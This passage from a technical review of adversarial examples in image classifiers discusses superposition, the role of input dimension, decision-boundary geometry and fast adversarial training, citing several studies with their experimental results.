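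The one exception was that vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this, but the ReLU may be responsible, because a feature that is present pushes its opposite's output below zero, where a small perturbation has no effect.

Changing the sparsity changes both the superposition and the data on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should bias the result against them, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU units switched on for an attack to pass through. They also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition, by training them on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice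 as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same effect in a brief test, but could eliminate superposition only with attacks 80% as long as the input.

The robust networks were often harder to fool than expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Elimadi asked why adversarial training reduces superposition. In a first experiment, all 100 features had the same range of strengths, and adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than ordinary networks did at each of four sparsity levels. Elimadi chose these levels, between 78% and 90%, because the difference appears there. At 98% sparsity and above, both kinds of network kept every feature. The dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the kept ones, but a dropped feature's weight vector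 has a length below 0.01, so its direction may not mean much.

In the second experiment, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. According to Elimadi, adversarial training first removes the features that an attacker can easily overwrite, and superposition falls because fewer features are left to store. This weakens one of Gorton and Lewis's arguments. If weakness made these features vulnerable, a fall in superposition after adversarial training doesn't show that overlaps caused the vulnerability.

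### Classes that share a bottleneck

These networks reconstruct their inputs, so they have no labels for an attacker to change. Stevinson and colleagues built a classifier in which the true class is always known. Each input value is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The linear network compresses the evidence into m values and computes k logits from them, so the classes must overlap when k is greater than m.

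Let vᵢ be the direction in which input value i moves the compressed values, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions from which the network reads the logits of the correct class s and the target class t. The ℓ2 perturbation that raises the target's logit most relative to the correct one changes each input value in proportion to

vᵢ·(wₜ − wₛ)

An attacker therefore also changes the evidence for classes not involved in the attack if their directions overlap with wₜ − wₛ.

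Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Class A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, −1)/√2, and the network reads each class along its own direction. Suppose an input belongs to B and the attacker wants the label A. By the formula, the changes to the three values are in the ratio 1 : −1 : √2, so the largest is to the evidence for C. A perturbation of length 0.12 is enough:

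| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Logit before the attack | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.085 |
| Logit after the attack | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

B still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs A because the evidence for C raises A's logit and lowers B's. If C's direction were (1, 1)/√2, evidence for C would raise both logits equally and would not help the attacker change the output from B to A. Both arrangements have three features in two dimensions, so the number of features per dimension doesn't determine which attacks work.

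This formula gives the best perturbations, which PGD closely matched in small linear networks. Adding a ReLU to the output barely changed the result. Even without gradients, Square Attack reached a cosine of 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, so PGD should find it in any linear network, with or without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

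Stronger evidence comes from changing the amount of overlap. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the label also changed the true class. Adding classes while keeping the width fixed steadily lowered robust accuracy at ε = 0.2:

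| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Task difficulty, which also rises with the number of classes, can't be the whole explanation, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions was far more robust than the one with eight classes in two dimensions. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

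### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next tested vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. They inserted a bottleneck of m values just before the logits and attacked the networks with PGD. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on each class's logit, estimated from the input gradients, with the effect predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes, since any successful attack lowers the original class's logit relative to the target's. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

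| Values in the bottleneck | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation between the lists | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The narrower the bottleneck, the better the overlaps predicted which other logits an attack would move. Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend on three other image datasets and with ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 94% at every width. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also raised the logit for ships and lowered the one for horses.

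But the correlation comes partly from the architecture. With a bottleneck of two values, all ten logits depend on the same two numbers, so an attack that raises one logit relative to another has little freedom in how it moves the other eight. The correlation describes the side effects of an attack and doesn't explain why a small perturbation is enough.

The last column of the table fits this view poorly. Widening the bottleneck from two values to ten reduced the mean overlap by four fifths, yet robust accuracy hardly changed. The attack fooled the narrowest network on about 80% of the images it had classified correctly, and the widest on about 85%. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%, so Stevinson and colleagues take the flat robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability isn't a side effect of low capacity. That inference is fair, but it also means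 that overlap between the classes in the last layer did not make these networks fragile. Features might still overlap in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't control.

Overlap can also arise without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, a form of regularisation. The layer before the logits had 384 values, but its outputs varied mainly in a few directions. The researchers counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variance.

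| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions with 95% of the variance | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation between the lists | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The largest jump comes where the number of directions drops below the number of classes, as the theory would suggest. Stevinson and colleagues warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities, but in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers it protected against them. The correlation can't show whether regularisation makes a model more or less vulnerable, because it measures the pattern of an attack and not the size of perturbation needed.

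### Measuring superposition in real networks

Unlike the features of the small networks, those of a real network are not known in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's output as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 models that were adversarially trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to separate.

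This evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error, but adversarial training might confine a layer's output to fewer directions, which would make the output easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. They also counted active features in the last stage of a network. PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but FGSM raised it only to 128.

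Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction with a different measure. They computed each feature's share p of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder, and from these the number of "effective features":

F = exp(−Σ p log p)

If ten features have equal shares of the activation, F is 10. If one feature has half and 50 others have 1% each, F is only about 14. Superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

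If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the number of effective features (F). Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes reduced F and sometimes increased it. On tasks with two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value, while on tasks with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, but the deep layers gained up to four times as many. This gain disappeared when the network was a quarter of its usual width.

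These results contradict the simple claim that a network has to give up superposition to become robust. Interference could still play a role, because F counts features without measuring how much they overlap, and a network could add features in directions that an attacker can't exploit. The two ResNet-18 studies also used different images and measures, so both results could be right.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet change the superposition in an ordinary trained network while keeping everything else the same. That experiment would show how much of the vulnerability comes from overlaps between features. For now, the causal evidence comes mainly from small artificial networks.

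### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. The logistic regression that told 3s from 7s shows that it isn't necessary. That classifier has a single score and no hidden layer in which to pack features, yet the sign-aligned attack fooled it on nearly every digit. Pen strokes do overlap in the pixels, but that overlap comes from the images, not from compression by a network. In the weak-clues model of Tsipras and colleagues, each clue has its own input value, and a classifier that sums them is still fragile.

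The linear view needs a score that depends slightly on many input values, including some unrelated to the true class, but it doesn't explain where that dependence comes from. Superposition, where it occurs, provides an explanation, because every feature that overlaps the target gets a small weight in the score. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory gives another source for these weights, since the traces in their network come from how it was trained and would appear even if it had a unit for every pattern.

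Stevinson and colleagues hold that a feature's fragility depends on how the network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Ilyas and colleagues instead treat fragility as a property of the feature and the data.

The mislabelled-data experiment is hard for the interference view to explain. If perturbations acted only through unrelated features that happened to overlap the target, a new network trained on them should learn nothing about real images of the target class. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations combine features that are useful in their own right, but this doesn't explain why those features predict the target class.

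A possible answer comes from the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied. When features often occurred together and there was no room to make them perpendicular, the networks gave them directions with positive overlap. If image classifiers do the same, the features that overlap "deer" would tend to be ones that appear in pictures of deer, and a new network trained on perturbations that use them would learn patterns that help it recognize real deer. The interfering features would then include some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust.

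## Does vulnerability grow with the number of input values?

The linear view and the high-dimensional view both predict that larger inputs are easier to attack. The other three views don't depend on this being true. Goodfellow and colleagues based the prediction on the weighted sum. If an input has n values, each changed by ε, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, an aligned perturbation shifts the score by εmn. Doubling n therefore doubles the shift, even though no single value changes by more than before.

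Tanay and Griffin replied that the score w·x also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, so the ratio of shift to score stays the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, interpolating between the original pixels and adding a little noise at both sizes. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of 0.16 per pixel, so the perturbation was no less visible in the large images, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

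### When the score keeps pace

The disagreement comes down to an angle. If the constant b is zero, a linear classifier's ℓ2 margin is

|w·x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the input and the weights. An attacker therefore has to move the input by a fraction |cos θ| of its own length. The formula doesn't contain n, so a larger input is easier to attack only if it is closer to perpendicular to the weights.

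Suppose each of the n input values is 1 or −1 and every weight has size 1/√n. If the input is unrelated to the weights, its contributions to the score mostly cancel. If 55% of the contributions favour the correct class and 45% oppose it, the opposing ones cancel an equal number of favourable ones, and the remaining 10% add up to the score.

| | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the score for each unit of ε (‖w‖₁) | 55 | 388 |
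| Typical score, input unrelated to the weights | 1 | 1 |
| ε needed to change the label | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Score, 55% of contributions agree | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| ε needed to change the label | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The ε an attacker needs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the input is unrelated to the weights, but a larger input gives the attacker no advantage if its agreement with the weights stays steady as n grows. If the weights kept a fixed size instead of shrinking, the shift would grow in proportion to n, as Goodfellow and colleagues said, but the score would be larger by the same factor, so the required ε would not change.

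Enlarging a digit keeps agreement steady, because a pixel that agrees with its weight becomes about 51 similar pixels that can all agree. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a larger n always makes a classifier more vulnerable, but it can't show how neural networks behave on photographs.

### Networks before training

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues worked out how the gradient of an untrained network, whose weights are unrelated to the input, depends on n. Engineers usually give a unit with k inputs random starting weights of size about 1/√k, so that its output doesn't grow with k. For a unit connected to every pixel, ‖w‖₁ then grows in proportion to √n instead of n.

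The same holds for multilayer ReLU networks, whether fully connected or convolutional. The gradient with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that value to the output. A unit with k inputs starts with weights of variance 2/k, and its ReLU is off about half the time, so passing through it multiplies a path's expected squared contribution by 1/k. Widening a layer adds paths but weakens each one by the same factor. The expected square of each gradient entry is therefore 1/n for any depth and width, and the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows in proportion to √n.

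A large gradient makes a network vulnerable only if the score is small by comparison. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) proved that in very wide random networks, the nearest boundary is very unlikely to be much closer than 1/√n of the input's size, in any of the three norms. The theorems on random networks described earlier guarantee that it is not much farther away either. De Palma and colleagues also attacked 200 random networks at each of several input sizes. As n grew, the median ℓ2 distance stayed constant and the median ℓ∞ distance fell in proportion to 1/√n.

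Training the same kind of network on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 didn't change the order of magnitude of these distances. They hardly changed for real digits and fell to roughly a third for CIFAR-10. But the images in each dataset came in only one size, so this doesn't show how a trained network's margin depends on n.

### Copied pixels

To find out, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds input values but no information. They trained convolutional networks for each size, with the same number of parameters and with filters stretched to cover the same part of the picture. Accuracy on clean images didn't depend on size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images grew in proportion to the square root of the number of input values. PGD with a fixed budget per pixel also fooled the networks more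 often on larger images.

Adversarial training weakened this dependence on input size. Strong enough training removed it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about that strength. Strongly trained networks with the same clean accuracy were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

On training images, unlike test images, the gradients shrank steadily after an initial phase and stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, a network tends to return to the large gradients it started with. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

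A network could avoid the problem entirely, because Shafahi and colleagues proved that copying pixels leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged. Suppose a classifier withstands ℓ2 perturbations of length ε on the original images. When each pixel is copied into a b by b block, a network can average each block back into one pixel and apply the same classifier. Averaging shortens any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so this network withstands perturbations of length bε, which is the same typical change per pixel.

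In their experiments on enlarged MNIST digits, ordinary training didn't find such a classifier. The networks it produced were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits than on the originals. With adversarial training, the ℓ2 budget at which the networks failed doubled when the digits grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers.

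If an image contains two copies of one pixel, a linear classifier can weight them in different ways without changing its score on normal images. With a weight of 0.5 on each copy, a pixel of value v adds v to the score, and changing both copies by ε shifts the score by ε. With weights of 5 and −4, the pixel still adds v, but an attacker who raises the first copy by ε and lowers the second by ε shifts the score by 9ε. The training images don't favour either pair of weights, because the copies are always equal in the data. Regularisation favours equal weights, because their squares have the smallest sum, which is probably why Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier was no more vulnerable on larger images of digits. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so its extra vulnerability must arise less directly.

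### Photographs at four resolutions

Because a sharper photograph contains new detail rather than copies of the same pixels, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with high-resolution images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures in ten classes, one for each generator.

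They tested four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a CLIP image encoder with a small classifier on top. Each had four versions, with ordinary training, adversarial training, or one of two filters that clean up the input. Across three datasets and four resolutions, they tested 192 networks. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation of each image that fooled the network. They then recorded the mean squared change per input value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

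Mean squared change is an unfamiliar measure, so the table also gives its square root (the typical change per value) and the perturbation's total ℓ2 length. The figures are for the most robust network at each resolution.

| Images | Pixels a side | Mean squared change | Typical change per value | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 64 | 0.00067 | 0.026 | 2.9 |
| Seeds | 400 | 0.000043 | 0.0066 | 4.6 |
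| Food | 64 | 0.00032 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| Food | 400 | 0.000057 | 0.0075 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 64 | 0.000071 | 0.0084 | 0.9 |
| AI-generated | 400 | 0.0000031 | 0.0018 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell about 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for food and 23-fold for AI-generated pictures. The typical change per value fell by factors of 3.9, 2.4 and 4.8, respectively. Over the same range, the number of input values grew 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, so the total length of the perturbation still rose by factors of 1.6, 2.6 and 1.3.

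Whether the larger images were easier to attack therefore depends on how the size of the perturbation is measured. They would be harder to attack with a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length. But the ℓ2 length of the image itself grows in proportion to √n, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue for comparing attacks at a fixed change per value, which keeps the ratio of image length to perturbation length constant. By that measure, the larger images were easier to attack on all three datasets.

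These results fall between the two cases in the algebra. The change per value would have stayed the same if the score had grown as fast as the weights, and would have fallen 6.25-fold, in proportion to n^−0.5, if the images had been unrelated to the weights. The measured change fell in proportion to about n^−0.37 for seeds, n^−0.23 for food and n^−0.43 for AI-generated pictures.

Some individual networks lost much more robustness at higher resolutions than a comparison of the most robust network at each resolution shows. An adversarially trained MobileNet was the most robust network on AI-generated pictures at 64 pixels. At 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool it was about 340 times smaller, and the ℓ2 length of the change had dropped from 0.9 to 0.3. In the unrelated case, the length would stay constant, so something besides the number of values must have made this network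 more fragile.

The extra detail is one possible explanation. Networks were generally more accurate at higher resolutions, which suggests that they used the detail, and it may supply weak clues that an attacker can easily reverse. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect was strongest for AI-generated pictures because telling generators apart depends on weaker clues.

### The attacker's freedom

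A larger image also gives the attacker more values to change, which can matter even when the network's input stays the same size. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) separates the attacker's freedom from the input size by keeping the input at 150,528 values and confining the perturbation to a smaller subspace. For a linear score on n values, an attacker limited to m random directions needs an ℓ2 budget about √(n/m) times as large as one who can change all n values freely.

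The CLIP networks in the resolution experiment provide an unplanned test of this, because they resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. The encoder therefore always received 150,528 values, and its weights were frozen. Yet as image resolution rose from 64 to 256 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended networks fell 4.8-fold for seeds, 3.6-fold for food and 10-fold for AI-generated pictures.

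An attacker who alters a 64-by-64-pixel image controls only 12,288 values, and changes to them become coarse patterns when the network enlarges the image. If fine and coarse patterns affected the score equally, this attacker would need a mean squared change about 12 times as large as one who controls every value in the enlarged image. The measured falls in the required change are smaller than that, as expected if coarse patterns affect the network more. The number of values the attacker controls could therefore explain the whole effect in these networks, although the images also became sharper and the small classifier on top was trained separately at each resolution.

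### Choosing the wrong label

The class that a targeted attack has to reach might occupy only a small part of the input space, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the concentration argument to small sets. Suppose the network assigns at least a fraction V₀ of the cube of possible images to every class. Then at least half of the cube lies within an ℓ2 distance of about

√(ln(1/V₀)/π)

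of the target class, and from there the argument for untargeted attacks applies. For V₀ = 0.001 the extra distance is about 1.5, whatever the value of n. Spread over all the values, this is 0.013 per value for a 64-pixel image and 0.002 for a 400-pixel one.

The theorem implies that the extra change becomes negligible relative to the change an untargeted attack needs, if the untargeted change per value stays fixed as n grows. In the experiments, the untargeted change per value fell, so the extra change may not become negligible by comparison. The theorem also assumes that images are spread through the cube, which the same study's volume measurements contradict.

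The table shows how many times larger the mean squared change had to be for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one, averaged over target classes.

| Images | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| AI-generated | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

A targeted perturbation was about 1.5 to 2 times as long as an untargeted one, and up to 2.5 times as long for the hardest target class. This ratio fell as resolution increased for the photographs, but not for the AI-generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues warn that the perturbations at the highest resolutions are so small that numerical error can distort the ratios. They also tuned the step size for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones, so the true ratios may be lower.

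They stress that the absolute gap in mean squared change shrank on every dataset, but it shrank partly because both kinds of attack needed smaller changes. In ℓ2 length, the gap between the averages shrank only for seeds, from 2.7 to 2.3. It grew from 1.7 to 3.2 for food and from 0.8 to 1.2 for AI-generated pictures. Targeted attacks do get easier per value as images grow, but the evidence is weak that choosing the label comes to require almost no extra change.

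### Architecture or data

The experiments with copied pixels show that increasing image size can make a network more fragile even when the data don't require it to be. Daniely and Schacham point out that their theorem on random networks also covers inputs that some other classifier could handle robustly. They consider these cases the most relevant, since people recognise images without being fooled.

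If the network is at fault, a different architecture might help, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest average pooling, which replaces a block of k values with their mean. Each value then gets a fixed weight of 1/k, much smaller than the usual random weight of about 1/√k. They proved that if a network shrinks the image only by average pooling, down to a single value per channel, the ℓ1 norm of its gradient before training no longer grows with n. On CIFAR-10, trained networks with average pooling were more robust than similar networks that shrank the image in other ways, and about as accurate. But the benefit was smaller than predicted, because training had increased the average-pooling networks' gradients about tenfold. The comparison used only one image size, so it doesn't show whether average pooling stops vulnerability from growing with n in trained networks.

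Vulnerability also depends on the data, as the different results for seeds, food and AI-generated pictures suggest, but extra detail isn't always harmful. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, at 256 pixels a side and at smaller sizes. Ordinary networks were again more vulnerable at higher resolutions. With adversarial training, however, the full-size photographs gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than the smaller ones. The larger images contained information that made robust classification easier, but ordinary training did not use it.

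Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not establish how much of the trend comes from geometry, from the images or from the networks. Shrinking a photograph reduces the number of values but also changes the amount of detail and the attacker's freedom. Copying pixels leaves the detail unchanged but produces images unlike real photographs. Separating these causes would require attacking photographs that have the same detail at every size with the same set of patterns.

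## Is it the direction that matters, or special points?

An attacker has to find a special point if a network's errors sit in tiny isolated spots, but if the errors fill broad regions, any step that goes far enough in roughly the right direction will cause an error, and one gradient may be enough to find that direction. Concentration of measure puts errors close to most inputs in either case, but the linear view holds only if the direction matters, not the exact point.

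### Pockets of error

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to suggest that adversarial examples occur at isolated points. They could not see how a network that classifies new images accurately could fail on images that look the same as those. They suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that they never appear in a test set, yet so dense that there is one near every image, just as there is a rational number near every real number.

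Tanay and Griffin spelled out the analogy with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and is wrong only on the rational ones. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes every test, although there are errors arbitrarily close to every input. They then asked what mechanism would lead a network to learn such a strange rule. The analogy can't hold literally for standard networks, because their logits change continuously with the input. If a wrong class has the highest logit at one point, it also has the highest logit at every point close enough to it, so each pocket must have some width.

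An experiment in the same paper by Szegedy and colleagues counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in narrow pockets. They computed the smallest perturbations that fooled three MNIST networks, which averaged about 0.06 per pixel, and then lengthened them to 0.1 without changing their direction. Each network still misclassified every image. If the pockets were small, the longer perturbations should often have overshot them.

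Goodfellow and colleagues argued that to fool a model, a perturbation only needs to have a positive dot product with the loss gradient and be large enough. They plotted the ten logits for an image of a 4 as they varied the perturbation size ε along its FGSM direction. The correct class had the highest logit only in a narrow range around the original image. Further out, the wrong predictions were stable over a wide range of ε and grew more extreme. The plot covers one direction for one image, so it shows that errors continue along the attack direction, but not how many other directions also cause errors.

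### How flat the boundary is

A broader test limits the attacker to m random directions. *Robustness of classifiers* extends the √(n/m) rule for this case from flat boundaries to curved ones and checks it on trained networks.

The paper measures the curvature of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls. At each boundary point, it uses the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. If the attacker can use 1% of the directions, the theorem requires a radius of roughly 500 times the image's margin. The perturbation is then about ten margins long and runs almost parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a ball of this radius curves away by 10²/(2 × 500) = 0.1 margins, which hardly changes the result.

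The trained networks behaved almost as if their boundaries were flat. With a flat boundary, an attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions would need a perturbation about 10 times as large as the worst-case one. The measured averages for four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were between 10.4 and 11 times. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, there would be no reason to expect such a regular result. In one example, random noise, a perturbation built from ten random directions and the worst-case perturbation all caused a cauliflower to be classified as an artichoke. In another, the attacker could add only the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions, sizes and intensities, and an invisible mixture of them made a network classify the image as a pineapple.

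In plots of planes that contained the shortest perturbation and one random direction, the boundary bent little, except where the boundaries of two classes met. The plots don't cover the directions an attacker would choose, and the boundary might bend more in those.

### Counting the directions that lead across

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular directions lead to an error. For a linear score and an ℓ2 budget, the answer follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines of the angles between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. To reach the boundary within the budget ε, each direction needs a cosine of at least the margin divided by ε. The number of directions is therefore at most

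(ε / margin)²

The number of directions depends as much on the perturbation budget as on the network. A budget of five times the margin allows 25 directions, and a budget of ten times the margin allows 100.

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image for a fully connected network, using perturbations of length 5 (about 0.18 per pixel). The most vulnerable images had over 200. Random perturbations of the same length, drawn from the space these directions span, fooled the network 99% of the time. A convolutional network had about 15 directions, and perturbations drawn from their span fooled it 80% of the time.

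An ℓ∞ budget allows something similar. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows how to build k perpendicular patterns of +ε and −ε. Each pattern's dot product with the gradient's signs is 1/√k of the maximum. For k = 100, each pattern matches only 55% of the signs. In the earlier example with 150,528 equal weights, each would still shift the score by about 0.59, nearly 40 times the typical effect of random signs.

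*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) objects that Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered images to the valid pixel range, which changes the directions of the perturbations. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two of the clipped perturbations were exactly perpendicular. Directions that are not perpendicular can still span as many dimensions, so the objection makes the count of 44 unreliable but does not show that it is far too high.

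Their own method keeps the pixels in range during the search. It looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They applied it to 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, and stopped after finding 50 directions for every image, so the true number could be much higher. The table shows the share of images whose label changes within a given ℓ2 length, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

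| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

The tenth direction was almost as effective as the first at fooling the ordinary network. Perturbations for that network were still hard to see at the 50th direction, while those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable at about the 20th.

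Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, though in a few cases it was much greater between two directions than along either. They conclude that the errors are not isolated. This evidence is limited because they reported only boundary points that were valid images, with pixels in the allowed range. For the ordinary network, these made up as little as 40% of the sampled mixtures, and the missing points are probably the more distant ones. The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white. With six directions, 90% of the boundary points for the ordinary network were out of range, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

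The results also suggest that the class boundaries curve. If the boundaries between the ten classes were exactly flat, this search could find at most nine directions, because each one uses up the gradient towards one rival class. An inexact search can leave part of a gradient for later directions to use, but that probably doesn't explain all 50 short directions.

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points for 50 images, using networks with smooth units so that curvature was well defined. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved much more in the directions the search had found than in random ones, which explains why random cross-sections look flat. It also curved more next to adversarial examples than between two test images.

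Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. The training method affected both distance and curvature more than the architecture did. A classifier with a flat boundary can therefore be robust, as with Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, where a linear classifier had a large margin.

### Training on perturbed images

For an attacker, what matters is how far the gradient at the image remains a good guide. Adversarial training gives the clearest evidence, because it can work with one-step attacks only as long as they find nearly the worst perturbation. It looks for the weights that minimise

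the sum over training images of the largest L(x + δ, y) within the budget

where L is the loss and y the correct label. Nobody can compute the largest loss exactly in a deep network, so training alternates between two steps:

1. Attack a small batch of images using the network's current weights.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the attack and averaged the loss on attacked and clean images. Mądry and colleagues used PGD. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM and one for ordinary training.

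In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried to make the one-step version work. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, then tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
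| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

With a random start, one-step training worked almost as well as PGD training and took less than a fifth of the time. In the two failures, the networks became fairly robust at first, and then their accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to zero. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting, and found that stopping training just before the drop preserved some of the robustness.

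### When the gradient turns within the budget

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the gradient. FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. To measure how nearly this holds, they computed the average of

cos(g(x), g(x + η))

where g is the input gradient of the loss and η is random noise that changes each value by at most ε. This gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout and about 0 if it turns by a right angle.

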